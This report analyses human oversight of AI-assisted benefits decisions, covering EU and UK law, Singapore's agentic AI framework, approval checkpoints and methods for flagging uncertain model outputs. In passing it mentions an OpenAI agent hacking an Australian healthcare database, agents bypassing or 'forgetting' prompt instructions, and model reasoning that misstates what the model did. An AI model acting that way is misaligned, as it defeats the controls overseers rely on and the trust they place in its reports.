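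The duties don't apply yet. The Commission proposed postponing them in November 2025, and the postponement is now law. The amending regulation, number 2026/1744 according to ICTRecht's *The Digital Omnibus for AI is here* (2026), appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July 2026. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) confirms that it took effect three days later. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) gives the new dates.

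| High-risk systems | Original date | Date now |
|---|---|---|
| Listed uses, including public benefits | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI built into regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Before the amendment, the Act also had a later deadline, 2 August 2030 according to Shoosmiths, for high-risk systems intended for public authorities. Article 22 and national law therefore matter far more than the AI Act for someone refused a benefit in 2026.

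In November 2025, the Commission also proposed rewording Article 22 in a separate bill. The change would mainly loosen the exception for contracts, which would be of little use to a benefits office because it needs legal authorisation anyway.

### Britain lifts most of the ban

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22, which covers automated decisions, with Articles 22A to 22D. The Act's main data protection changes took effect in February 2026, around the time of Slaughter and May's *ICO updates on plans for supporting economic growth*.

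An organisation no longer needs one of the three exceptions for most solely automated decisions. It can generally make them on any ordinary legal basis for using personal data, such as a public task, if it provides four safeguards. It must give the person information about the decision and let her give her views, obtain human intervention, and contest the result.

Stricter conditions remain for decisions that rest even partly on "special category" data, which includes health, ethnicity and religion. The organisation needs either explicit consent or a substantial public interest combined with a contract or legal authority. These conditions could affect benefits offices more than it first appears, because a language model reads the whole file, while a traditional program uses only the fields its designers chose. If the file contains a hospital letter, the office would struggle to show that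 the letter did not influence the recommendation.

Under the old ban, as Shoosmiths points out, a council had a good reason to involve an official before each decision, because that kept the process outside Article 22. The reform has largely removed that reason. A council can now let software decide first and have an official review only the cases where the affected person asks for it.

The government's advice is still more cautious. Its *AI Playbook*, a voluntary guide quoted by Shoosmiths, advises public bodies to avoid fully automated decisions on significant matters and to have a person review generative AI output before it leads to a destructive or irreversible action, such as sending emails or modifying records. This action-level trigger would stop the agent that is about to end Joan Pell's payments. But the playbook dates from February 2025, and part of its advice is based on the ban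 that Parliament has since relaxed.

The 2025 Act also lets ministers specify which kinds of decision count as significant and which kinds of human involvement count as meaningful. If they listed a quick approval screen as meaningful involvement, refused applicants would lose these safeguards without any change in how the office works.

The ICO's guidance on automated decision-making is still a draft, published for consultation on 31 March 2026. The ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) page keeps the previous version available until the new one is final. In July the ICO expected to finish in "Winter 2026", and its *AdTech 3.0* (2026), published on 13 November, still described the guidance as forthcoming. A new body, the Information Commission, had taken over the ICO's functions on 30 September, according to DCMS's *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data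 protection regulator* (2026).

A statutory code on AI and automated decisions will follow, which the regulator will take into account when enforcing the law. In October, the regulator asked for evidence on AI agents to help with the code. *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence* (Rijo, 2026) lists automated decision-making among the request's six themes.

### What makes a review real

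European and British regulators broadly agree on what a reviewer needs but differ in how much they ask of the employer. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)*, from May 2026, turns its 2025 analysis into a list of working conditions that an EU institution can check itself against. The checklist is for self-assessment and doesn't test whether an institution complies with the law.

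| The reviewer needs | ICO draft | EDPS checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | Training and qualifications to understand the system's output, limits and risks | Expertise in the subject, and training with known failures and on automation bias |
| Time | No minimum, but the review must come while the result can still change | A maximum workload per shift, and no other tasks during oversight |
| Information | The data and factors behind the decision | Plain-language reasons, traceable grounds and confidence scores |
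| Authority | Discretion to alter the decision | A written power to override, and to halt the whole system without reprisal |

The ICO's draft and the checklist differ mainly on time. The draft requires the reviewer to consider the relevant data in every case, which implies enough time to read it, but a manager could miss the implication. The checklist includes a workload limit, which is harder to miss, but it doesn't suggest a number, so an office could set its limit at 400 cases a shift and still tick the box.

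Shoosmiths describes a good review as timely, meaningful and competent, but doesn't offer a test of its own. It argues that organisations have a duty to train reviewers and check the quality of their work. It says a poor review might technically satisfy Article 22 but would probably breach the wider duty to account for how an organisation uses personal data. It refers councils to the Dutch data protection authority's guidance, *Meaningful human intervention in algorithmic decision-making*, for practical advice on managing reviewers.

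Checking a job description is not enough to establish that a reviewer has real authority to override a system. In Poland, for example, job centres used an algorithm from 2014 to 2019 to sort unemployed people into three groups that received different levels of support. Advisers could override the result, but according to the EDPS, they had too many cases, too little training and no clear guidance on when to do so. The EDPS also reports that some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from above.

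In the checklist, the EDPS also argues that a system shouldn't be in use if it needs frequent human intervention to work correctly. This is right in principle, since reviewers can't make up for bad software. But it could encourage the same behaviour, because a manager who likes the system now has a reason to keep the number of overrides low. The checklist partly counters this by asking institutions to plant anomalies and measure how operators respond. A low number of overrides is very little reason to trust a system unless its reviewers have caught planted errors.

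The EDPS also wants more than one person, each working independently, to oversee decisions with legal effects or a high impact. For a benefits office, that would mean two officials for almost every refusal. Most offices could not afford this, and one official with twenty minutes would probably review a case better than two with ten minutes each, because the second would only repeat a hurried reading.

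### When the applicant has to ask

Joan Pell's own request for human review is the most likely of all the triggers in these countries to catch a fact that the model left out, because she knows who lives with her.

But the affected person may not know that software was involved. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft impact assessment, finds that people often don't know when an organisation has used automated decision-making, what data it used or how it reached the decision. Unclear routes for challenging a decision also stop some people from doing so. The document also reports that 91% of British adults are concerned that computers will increasingly make important decisions about them without human input, but this general concern doesn't help someone who doesn't know that a computer refused her.

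The Court of Justice strengthened the right to an explanation in February 2025, when it ruled in an Austrian credit-scoring case that organisations must explain the "procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data. A general description of how language models work would not meet that standard. In its draft, the ICO similarly expects an audit trail of the key points in the decision. The most useful explanation for Joan Pell would be a list of the facts the city used, because she can check those herself.

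A deeper problem is that the agency decides whether the right applies. If it classifies the model as decision support, it can leave the right to human intervention out of the letter. According to the impact assessment, many organisations describe their systems this way. These descriptions are sometimes wrong. SCL's *ICO consults on updated guidance on automation in recruitment* reports the regulator's finding that many employers who automate recruitment are probably making solely automated decisions. An unsuccessful applicant can't tell whether anyone opened her file.

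Joan Pell may have another route in Britain. When a public body uses personal data for a public task, people can object under Article 21, whether or not an official took part. The body must then stop using the data unless it can show compelling grounds to continue. Shoosmiths argues that a person must examine at least the purpose and nature of the practice, though not necessarily the individual decision. A review limited to the practice might eventually improve the software, but it would not get her rent paid.

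Even a successful request may lead to a poor review. Shoosmiths asks whether the law entitles people to a new decision by a human, or whether the organisation could rerun the software with settings a human has checked. The ICO's draft strongly supports the first reading, since it says the reviewer should have the original facts and consider any new evidence from the applicant. If the city only reran the model on her file, the model could leave out the nephew again.

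The number of requests for human review is a poor measure of how many decisions are wrong. Suppose software refuses 10,000 people, 500 of them by mistake. If 50 of those 500 request a review, along with 150 people who were refused correctly, reviewers receive 200 requests. Even if they judge every one correctly, they reverse 50 refusals and leave 450 mistakes in place.

| What the agency could report | Result |
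|---|---|
| Reversals as a share of requests | 25% |
| Reversals as a share of all refusals | 0.5% |
| Refusals that were really wrong | 5% |

The ICO asks organisations to monitor how often reviewers change contested decisions, because frequent changes may point to a fault in the system. This is a useful warning, but it doesn't measure the error rate because it leaves out people who were wrongly refused and never objected. Agencies should publish the numbers of automated refusals, requests for human review and reversals together, and check a random sample of uncontested refusals to estimate how many were wrong.

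Delay is another weakness. Under the British rules, the city must act on a request within one month, or three if the case is complex. None of the four safeguards requires the city to continue payments in the meantime. If the city doesn't respond, Joan Pell can complain to the regulator, the ICO, but that may also be slow. Computer Weekly's *UK data regulator slammed over lack of action on complaints* (2026) reports that critics accused the ICO of ignoring thousands of complaints and threatened legal action.

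An agency could fix much of this without waiting for a court to define "solely". Whenever a model has summarised the file or recommended the outcome, the refusal letter should mention the model, list the facts the model supplied and offer a review by an official who will read the original documents. Existing payments should continue until that official has decided. The agency should offer this review even if a person signed the first refusal, because the applicant cannot know what that person read.

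## Singapore: approval before an AI agent acts

A refused applicant can ask for a review only after the decision, and by then an AI agent may already have stopped her payments. Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (IMDA, 2026) recommends that organisations define the points at which an agent must wait for a human to approve its next step.

The digital minister, Josephine Teo, announced the framework in Davos on 22 January 2026, according to *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), published by her Ministry of Digital Development and Information (MDDI). IMDA published a revised version in May after feedback from more than 60 companies.

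### Voluntary for companies, unclear for agencies

The framework is voluntary guidance for any organisation that uses agents. Singapore has no legislation specifically on AI, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026). In May, a member of parliament asked what would turn the framework into enforceable rules for high-risk sectors. MDDI (2026) replied that organisations should not let agents take high-stakes or irreversible actions without human review, but it did not say what would make this compulsory. MDDI (2026) made no commitment when asked in July whether it would require human oversight of fully automated decisions.

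In October, after an OpenAI agent hacked into an Australian national healthcare database, a Singaporean senior minister of state said the government was reviewing how to strengthen its frameworks for agents, according to Tan's *Existing guidelines apply to agentic AI risks; government reviewing safeguards* (2026).

Singapore's own agencies must follow government-wide requirements for procurement, governance and security, and MDDI (2026) told parliament in August that they "must implement appropriate safeguards and human oversight". GovTech, the agency that builds the government's digital services, says in *Instruction Manual for ICT&SS Management* that the government's IT manual, IM8, sets requirements based on how critical and sensitive a system is. The only public parts of the manual are extracts on data protection, according to *Singapore Government Instruction Manual on ICT&SS Management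 (IM8)*, a page by the compliance vendor The Art of Service. An outsider therefore can't tell whether an agency must have a person approve a payment before an AI agent makes it.

GovTech is piloting a set of AI tools that it plans to give to about 150,000 public officers. According to GovInsider's *Singapore gears up to scale public sector's use of AI agents*, the tools block agents from deleting files or emailing anyone outside the government. IMDA's framework is less strict and would allow both actions with a person's approval. Under a ban, nobody can approve these actions without checking them. But an official who wants to email an applicant must then send the message herself, and she may paste in the agent's draft without reading it.

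GovTech was also still developing a register of agents and the officers responsible for them in early November, according to AsiaOne's *Who answers for AI agents?* (2026). The register will help identify who has to answer for an agent after something goes wrong, but it won't prompt that officer to look at a particular payment before it is made.

### Four kinds of checkpoint

IMDA lists four kinds of action that could require approval.

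| Checkpoint | IMDA's examples | In Joan Pell's case |
|---|---|---|
| High-stakes actions | Editing sensitive data; final decisions in fields such as healthcare or law; anything that may create liability | Refusing her housing benefit |
| Irreversible actions | Permanently deleting data, sending messages, making payments | Emailing her landlord that the benefit has ended |
| Outlier or atypical behaviour | Opening a database outside the agent's task; choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median | Searching her medical records |
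| Limits set by the user | Purchases above an amount the user chooses | An official asks to approve every case that involves a child |

Irreversible actions are the easiest for software to detect. An agent needs a particular tool to send, delete or pay, so the software can hold every request to use that tool for approval. High-stakes actions are harder to detect because the same tool may edit a misspelt street name or somebody's income, so the agency has to list the fields and decisions that count as high-stakes.

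IMDA's examples fit companies better than benefits offices. The list includes making a payment because a company loses money when an agent pays the wrong person. A benefits office would have to add stopping a payment under high-stakes actions, since that is the step that would harm Joan Pell.

The framework is also inconsistent about small payments. The list treats any payment as irreversible, but elsewhere IMDA describes an agent that asks for approval only before paying more than a set amount. That may suit a company that can absorb small losses, but in a benefits office, a threshold of €1,000 would let most of the payments people live on go out without approval.

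The checkpoint for atypical behaviour catches agents that stray from their task, if the software can recognise typical behaviour. It would not help Joan Pell, because an agent that overlooked her nephew would apply the limit for one person and draft a refusal, as it does correctly in hundreds of other cases.

Under the fourth checkpoint, users can add limits to those the organisation has set. In public administration, the user could be an official or a citizen with their own agent. Google and three Singaporean agencies tested agents that help people apply for social assistance. One test checked whether the agent left out personal details that the application didn't need. In a significant number of cases it included them, sometimes because it treated all the information it had as required. A citizen who had to approve the form before the agent submitted it could delete those details.

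### When nobody can approve

An approval rule needs to cover times when no approver is available. IMDA suggests denying an action by default if the agent can't reach a human supervisor, or if it attempts something new that no approval policy covers. The framework lists this as one of several monitoring measures, so an organisation could follow most of the framework without adopting it.

The second half of the rule requires human review when an agent attempts a kind of action that no policy covers. Suppose an office has approval policies for sending emails and releasing payments, but nobody has thought about changes of address. The first time the agent tries to change an address, the software blocks the action and an official has to decide whether to allow it. In Japan, by contrast, once the ministry has accepted an employee's agent, the agent can do anything its tools permit.

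However, the rule applies only to new kinds of action. Refusing an applicant who cares for a relative's child is the same kind of action as refusing anyone else, so applicants with unusual circumstances get no extra protection when the outcome is routine.

Denying a request when nobody answers is also safer for some actions than for others. If the agent requests approval at six on a Friday evening to stop Joan Pell's payments, denial lets them continue over the weekend. If the request is to release her first payment, denial delays it until Monday. An office that denies by default should therefore name a deputy approver and set a deadline for each kind of action, neither of which IMDA mentions.

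IMDA advises organisations to enforce approval outside the language model, in the surrounding system, where possible, because an agent may bypass or "forget" an instruction in its prompt. For example, the payment software could reject any request from the agent that lacks an official's approval. IMDA also recommends testing before launch whether the agent asks for approval when it should. In October it released a starter kit for testing agents, according to *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents for safety* (Chee, 2026).

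IMDA recommends that organisations decide in advance which changes will trigger a new review of the system. Its examples include model updates, modified tools, worse performance and changes in the organisation's circumstances. The last example goes further than Canada's list because it could cover a rise in applicants who take in relatives' children. IMDA suggests a lighter review for small prompt changes, though even these can affect what a summary leaves out.

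### A help desk that sorts its tickets

The framework's most detailed example of how to divide work between an agent and people comes from Dayos, a software company that replaced its IT ticketing system with an agent. The agent reads every internal request and either resolves it or passes it to a person. Before launch, the company scored each type of ticket on how bad a mistake would be, whether the company could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step.

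| Share of tickets | Examples | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | Password resets, access requests, status enquiries | Resolve the ticket once the user confirms; a reviewer audits a selection every two weeks |
| 30% | Corrections to accounts and data links, failed connections | Diagnose the problem and propose a fix, which an engineer must approve |
| 10% | Software releases, security changes, changes to permissions | Nothing; people do the work |

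The scheme is simple enough for staff to apply without measuring the model's confidence. It also includes an outright ban, which many approval schemes lack. But Dayos sells the platform the agent runs on, and the example includes no error rates. The company's reported saving of $121,000 a year in licences does not show that the tickets are in the right tiers.

Access requests may not be fully reversible. Dayos treats them as if they are, because an administrator can withdraw access the next day, but somebody may have read a confidential file by then. A government agency should ask whether it can undo the harm, which is a stricter question than whether it can undo the action.

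The first tier also relies on the user to confirm that the agent has solved the problem. Someone who has asked for a new password will notice immediately if it doesn't work, but someone applying for a service may not know that an agent has misread their application.

### The same questions in a grants office

Suppose Joan Pell applies to her city for a one-off grant of €600 to buy a bed and a desk for her nephew. The grants office has an agent that reads applications, emails applicants and releases payments. Dayos's three questions would sort its actions roughly like this:

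| Action | How bad is a mistake? | Can the office undo the harm? | Can a person review it? | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarise the application | Depends on who relies on it | Yes, until someone does | A sample | Agent alone, with audits |
| Email a receipt | Minor | Yes, with a second email | Hardly worth the time | Agent alone, with fixed wording |
| Email a request for missing papers | Moderate; she may give up | Partly | Yes | An official approves |
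| Email a refusal | Serious | Only if she objects | Yes | An official reads the file and approves |
| Release €600 | Moderate | Only if the recipient pays it back | Yes | An official approves |
| Change her bank details | Serious | Rarely, once the money has gone | Yes | The agent may not do it |

The first row, summarising, is the least secure. The summary stays inside the office, but if it omits the nephew, the refusal three rows down will look correct. The office can let the agent summarise alone only if the official who approves a refusal reads the original application. Otherwise the summary should be in the same tier as the refusal.

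Dayos's percentages won't carry over to a grants office either. Many requests to an IT help desk are about forgotten passwords, but every grant application ends in a payment or a refusal. Under these rules, each application needs at least one approval, so an office that hoped to automate 60% of its cases could not do so.

The third question is awkward for a public body because the example doesn't explain what to do when a mistake would be serious but a person can't realistically review the action. A company might accept the risk, but a grants office should not let the agent take that action. Otherwise, a staff shortage would become a reason to let software refuse applicants without human review.

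### What the approver sees

IMDA wants approval requests to be short and clear, without long logs or raw data. A request should state the risk and can include details such as a confidence score. For a simple step, such as opening a database, the approver only needs to accept or reject the request. For a complicated step, IMDA suggests letting the approver edit the agent's plan before the agent continues. For high-risk actions, an organisation can require a written justification before the approver accepts or rejects.

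It is sensible that the justification applies to both answers. If only rejections needed one, a tired official would approve.

Brevity is more of a problem. A short approval request in Joan Pell's housing benefit case might read: "Refuse. Income €1,900, limit €1,600, household of one. Risk: high." It is clear, and an official who checks the income against the payslips will find a match. But the request would be much more useful if it also gave the income she declared and listed the documents that the summary doesn't draw on, in this case a handwritten note. Software can produce this list by comparing the summary's references with the file's contents, and the list adds only a line or two.

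Adding the agent's own reasoning would be of limited help. IMDA warns that the reasoning a model writes out may not faithfully explain what it did. An official who reads a plausible explanation for the €1,600 limit may even be less likely to open the file.

### Signs of weak review

Because approvers grow tired and come to trust an agent that is usually right, IMDA recommends regular audits of the approvals themselves. It suggests three signs to look for:

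- a low override rate, meaning that reviewers rarely reject or change what the agent proposes, which may indicate rubber-stamping
- short response times, which may indicate automation bias or fatigue
- reviewers whose decisions differ sharply from those of their peers

An agency can collect all three from its logs at almost no cost. None of them is proof, since an accurate agent also produces few overrides. Response times are most informative when compared with the length of the file, because a reviewer can easily check a receipt in forty seconds but needs far longer for a refusal with twelve attachments.

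The comparison with peers could mislead managers who read it carelessly. If nine officials each reject 2% of the agent's proposals and the tenth rejects 12%, the tenth is the outlier, but she may be the only one who opens the files. An agency should recheck a sample of both her cases and her colleagues' before deciding whose oversight has failed.

### Many small approvals or a few large ones

Suppose the grants office receives 1,000 applications a month. It could ask an official to approve four steps in each: the summary, the finding on eligibility, the email, and the payment or refusal. At two minutes a step, this would take about 133 hours a month. A single eight-minute approval per application would take the same time.

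With four approvals, the official answers 4,000 requests a month, nearly all of them correct, and is likely to start approving them without checking. GovTech had a similar problem when it gave coding agents to its developers. It reduced the strain on approvers by letting agents run some commands in a sealed-off part of the computer without asking permission each time. This works for code because a developer can test it before it affects anyone, but an email to an applicant can't be tested that way.

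An official who gives a single approval at the end sees the outcome but not the steps that led to it. IMDA warns that a mistake in one step can grow in later ones, as when an invented stock figure causes a company to reorder too much or too little. In Joan Pell's case, the mistake is in the summary. By the time the refusal reaches an official, the household size, the income limit and the letter all agree, so nothing in the request looks wrong.

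Two other companies in the framework try to reduce the number of approval requests. Terminal 3, a data privacy firm, uses an agent to run its monthly payroll. The head of human resources approves each run in advance and sets its limits, including which staff records the agent may use and the maximum total transfer. The system blocks anything outside those limits. This requires only one approval a month, but a mistake within the limits goes through. A grants office with a ceiling of €60,000 for 100 grants would stop an agent from paying out €90,000, but not from sending Joan Pell's €600 to somebody else.

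In a coding tool from the Chinese technology company Tencent, permission to edit files lasts for one session, while permission to run a particular command can be permanent for a project. If a later command resembles an approved one but looks suspicious, the tool can require approval again. A grants office could similarly approve the wording of receipts once and let the agent send them repeatedly. The office would still need to approve each refusal separately, since the facts differ.

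The office would do better to divide the eight minutes unequally. When the agent proposes a refusal, an official could spend six minutes checking the income and household against the original documents before the agent drafts the letter. She could then spend two minutes confirming that the letter matches what she found.

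## Detecting uncertain, unusual and high-stakes cases automatically

An official can spend six minutes checking a proposed refusal only if software stops the refusal before it takes effect, which is easy to automate. It is much harder for software to stop a summary that omits a relative, such as a nephew, because nothing in the text looks wrong.

### Fixed rules for stakes and rights

An agency can often detect high stakes with a few lines of code and data it already holds. A benefits office might start with these rules:

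| Rule | Data it needs | Where it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| The outcome is a refusal, a cut or a stop | The outcome field | The field says "pending", but the letter refuses |
| The monthly payment falls by more than €100 | The old and new amounts | A loss of €60 leaves someone unable to pay the rent |
| A child lives in the household | The household field | The child appears only in a letter |
| The applicant must leave her home within 30 days | The eviction date | Nobody has entered the date |

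For affected rights, the software needs only a list of the decision types that settle an entitlement.

These rules are also easy to audit. A rule always gives the same result for the same data, so an auditor can run it on last year's cases and list every one that should have reached an official. If a manager wants to raise the limit from €100 to €300, anyone with the data can calculate how many households would no longer get a review.

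Asking a language model whether a case is serious enough for an official would be a poor way to trigger review. *Think Before You Act* (Bandara, Gore and colleagues, 2026) proposes that AI agents reason about an organisation's rules before they act, but acknowledges that a model can answer the same question about a rule differently on different runs. The same refusal might therefore go to an official on one run and be issued without review on another.

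A fixed rule's main weakness is the data it relies on. A model could help by searching the documents for mentions of children and filling in the household field, which the rule would then use to decide whether the case needs human review.

Rules can catch some omissions if somebody lists in advance what an output must contain. *Human Oversight-by-Design for Accessible Generative IUIs* (Jerry, Moreno and Martínez, 2026) describes software that writes medication instructions for patients. The software sends a text to a reviewer if the dose contradicts the medication record or a known safety warning is missing, and it logs which signal triggered the review. The paper reports no tests with users, but the idea would suit a benefits office. An official there would review any refusal letter that omits the deadline for objecting and any summary that gives no source for the size of the household.

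Some designs combine stakes with uncertainty. *A Mathematical Framework for Legacy, Governance, and Decision Integrity in Enterprise AI* (Sarker, 2026) calculates risk as impact × (1 − confidence), both on a scale from 0 to 1. A refusal with an impact of 0.9 and a confidence of 0.95 has a risk of 0.045, and a receipt with an impact of 0.1 and a confidence of 0.6 has a risk of 0.04, so the two would get almost the same treatment.

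That is hard to defend if the confidence figure is unreliable. Sarker adds a separate limit on impact, above which software may not decide alone, whatever its confidence figure. This limit would protect applicants better than the multiplication. Sarker has tried the scheme only on simulated decisions.

### Signs that an output may be wrong

A rule can stop every refusal for human review, but it can't identify the wrong ones. Several methods try to do this by measuring how close the model came to producing a different output, or by comparing its output with another source.

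The method that requires the least computation uses token probabilities. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and calculates a probability for every possible next token. Suppose a model is writing a summary and, after "The applicant lives", gives "alone" a probability of 55% and "with" 40%. Software can record the gap of 15 percentage points and flag the summary for human review because the gap is small.

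Word probabilities take almost no extra computation, because the model calculates them anyway. But they measure the choice of words, so a model can appear uncertain when it is only choosing between "alone" and "by herself", which mean the same thing. If an agency uses a second model to calculate the probabilities, they reflect that model's uncertainty rather than the uncertainty of the model that wrote the text, as *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) points out.

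Models can also be far too confident. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, tested six freely available models on eight sets of tasks. Average confidence ranged from 74% to 97%, while error rates ran from 3% for extracting data into fixed fields to 80% for open factual questions. The models were most overconfident where they made the most mistakes. They are small by current standards, but an agency that runs a model on its own servers may well use a small one.

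An agency can also ask the model to rate its confidence as a number. The model generates this number the same way it generates the rest of its text, so the number needs testing like any other output. Ding (2026) tested this approach in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, using GPT-4.1-mini on 50 hard science questions. Stated confidence had a correlation of 0.21 with correct answers, where 1 would be perfect and 0 useless. Agreement among repeated answers had a correlation of 0.31, but with so few questions, neither method was clearly better. Software could extract a usable confidence figure for only 39 of the 50 questions.

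#### Agreement among repeated answers

The best-known way to measure agreement is semantic entropy. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) traces the idea to Kuhn and colleagues in 2023. Farquhar and colleagues then used it in *Nature* in 2024 to detect hallucinations, according to *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026). The method works in four steps:

1. The software asks the model the same question several times, with some randomness in the answers.
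2. It groups answers that mean the same. Two answers belong together if each implies the other.
3. It calculates each group's share, *p*, of all the answers.
4. It calculates the entropy, −Σ *p* ln *p*, which is zero if all answers fall into one group and rises as they spread out.

Suppose the software prompts a model ten times for the number of people in Joan Pell's household. Seven answers mean "one" and three mean "two". The entropy is −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.3 ln 0.3), or about 0.61. *HalluScan* (2026) divides this by the highest possible value, ln 10 for ten answers, to get a score between 0 and 1, in this case 0.27. The office has to decide whether that is high enough for a review.

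Farquhar and colleagues used the method to catch arbitrary errors, which change from one answer to the next. If the scanner couldn't read Joan Pell's handwriting, all ten answers would probably be "one" and the entropy would be zero. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* adds that models trained to follow instructions may vary their answers very little even when they are uncertain.

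Ding measured this problem using 265,000 answers from models in the GPT-4.1 family, 50 per question, collected by participants in a graduate computer science course. In 77% of the results on the science questions, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time, and 48% of those consistent answers were wrong. The smaller GPT-4.1-mini was less consistent but about as accurate. A more limited check on three Claude models found similar overconfidence.

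Reading a payslip is much easier than answering graduate-level science questions, so an office shouldn't expect half of the model's consistent answers to be wrong. But it should measure its own error rate before accepting them. Agreement predicted correctness better on mathematics problems, where the answer could be any whole number from 0 to 999, than on science questions with four options. If that carries over to benefits work, the office would learn more by repeatedly asking the model for the applicant's income than by repeatedly asking whether she qualifies.

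#### Disagreement between models

A second model may catch an error that the first one repeats. Demir (2026) tested this on US case law in *Commit or Abstain?*. The models had to choose which of several statements described what a cited case had decided, or answer that none did. In 1,670 of the 5,314 questions, Demir replaced the correct statement with a similar one from another case.

On its own, Gemini 3.8 Flash chose a wrong statement in 18.4% of the questions set aside for the final test. When Demir accepted its answer only if a second model agreed, wrong choices fell to 9.4%. The second model, pplx-decider, returns a probability for each option and writes no text, so it added only about 1% to the cost. But the share of questions that went to a person although the correct statement was available rose from 3.0% to 12.7%. Per 1,000 questions, that is 90 fewer wrong answers and 97 more such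 reviews, which seems worthwhile when a wrong answer could lead to someone losing their home.

The gain from using several models depends on their making different mistakes, and they often make the same ones. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5, on 305 multiple-choice questions. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

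Disagreement between models is more useful for flagging cases for human review than for choosing an answer by vote. All 15 models were wrong on only five of the 305 questions, so an office that accepted only unanimous answers would have let through at most five errors. However, it would have sent at least 205 questions to a person.

Disagreement between models may become a weaker warning sign as models improve. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that pairs of more accurate models agree more often when both are wrong.

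#### Checking each sentence against the file

Software can also split a summary into single claims and have a model search the file for each one. *When Citations Mislead?* (Demir and Canbaz, 2026) tested models on 3,396 claims about judgments by New York's highest court, giving them the full text of the judgments. The models had to label each claim as supported, contradicted or not found, and the best were up to 97% accurate. Missing support was harder for them to detect than contradiction, and plausible but invented citations caused the largest drop in accuracy. The invented telephone call in Joan Pell's summary is the same kind of error.

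Checkers do much worse when they have to find the source themselves. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, planted errors in excerpts from legal briefs and had AI agents look for the errors by searching legal databases. Some correct citations were missing from the free database the agents used, and weaker models often took this as proof that the citations were made up. GPT-5 flagged 25% of these citations and Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 66%. Of the missed errors that Liu and colleagues examined for GPT-5, 37% got through because the agent reached its 30-step limit before checking them.

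*Know Or Not* (Foo, Prasad and Khoo, 2025), from GovTech in Singapore, is the closest test to government work. It put 331 questions on immigration, pensions, health insurance and driving to GPT-4o, a 2024 model, after removing the fact needed to answer each one. Even with the best combination of instructions and search method, GPT-4o declined to answer only 61% of the time. A second model with web search then checked the answers GPT-4o did give, and passed 59% of the answers that were mostly incorrect.

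| Checker | Share of errors it flagged | Share of its flags that were right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 agent, legal citations | 84% | 41% |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.8, legal citations | 63% | 76% |
| Model with web search, Singapore policy answers | At most 41% | 99% |

The figures in the last column would probably be lower in a benefits office. Half of the brief excerpts in the citation test contained a planted error, and most of the Singapore answers were wrong, so a flag had a good chance of being correct. If only one summary in twenty is wrong, the same checker will raise many more false flags for each real error.

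Checking a summary is easier in a benefits office, because the file should contain everything the summary draws on and the checker needn't search the web. But checking the summary's sentences won't reveal what it leaves out, and Fox and colleagues found that AI checkers are poor at spotting omissions.

### Setting a threshold with a stated error rate

All of these methods except a simple yes-or-no check produce a score, and someone has to decide which scores trigger a review. Many offices would pick a round number such as 80%. Conformal methods instead use past cases with known answers to find a threshold that keeps errors below a stated rate.

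Kotte describes a version that works like this:

1. The office chooses a target, for example at most 10% errors among the outputs it accepts without review. It also chooses how much risk of missing the target it will tolerate, for example 10%.
2. Officials establish the correct result for a sample of past cases, and software gives each output a reliability score.
3. The software starts with a strict threshold that accepts only the highest scores. It calculates the error rate among the accepted outputs and adds a safety margin, which shrinks as the number of accepted cases grows.
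4. If the total is within the target, the software loosens the threshold and repeats the calculation. It stops at the first threshold that fails and keeps the last one that passed.

In the simplest version, the margin is √(ln(2/δ) / 2n), where n is the number of accepted cases and δ is the tolerated risk. With 500 accepted cases and a δ of 10%, the margin is about 5.5 percentage points, so the threshold passes only if officials find errors in at most 4.5% of the cases. With 100 accepted cases, the margin is over 12 points, and the threshold fails even if officials find no errors.

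Stricter targets need far more data. For a target of 1%, the simplest version needs about 15,000 accepted cases with no errors. A tighter formula that Kotte also tests reduces this to about 700. A city could collect that many, but officials would have to check each one carefully.

Even a detector that ranks every wrong output ahead of every correct one requires a minimum amount of human review. If a model gets a share μ of its outputs wrong and the office wants an error rate of at most α among the outputs it doesn't review, it must send at least (μ − α) / (1 − α) of all outputs to a person. With 20% errors and a target of 5%, that is about 16%. An office should calculate this minimum before it buys a detector, since it may be more than its staff can handle.

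The guarantee holds only if new cases resemble the past ones. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) offers a similar guarantee under the same condition. Kotte deliberately violated this condition by setting thresholds on one dataset and using them on another, where the model's error rate was above the target. The error rate among accepted outputs exceeded the target in 14 of 16 such tests. Methods that adjusted the threshold during the test failed just as often. A city would take the same risk if it set its threshold on single applicants and then opened the system to families.

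Agents make this harder because each action can change the situation in which they take the next one. *CORA* (2026) uses a conformal threshold to limit harmful actions by agents that operate a phone, and it cites research on the extra difficulties that arise when data depend on what came before.

Even when the guarantee holds, it covers only the average error rate. Suppose an office accepts 1,000 outputs, and 20 of them concern people who care for relatives' children. If eight of those 20 are wrong, they add 0.8 percentage points to the overall error rate. The office could meet a 5% error target and still get 40% of these cases wrong.

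The guarantee also depends on officials having found the correct results in step 2. If they checked the past cases as poorly as tax officials in Rhineland-Palatinate checked their random sample, the threshold would be too lenient and the stated error rate would be wrong.

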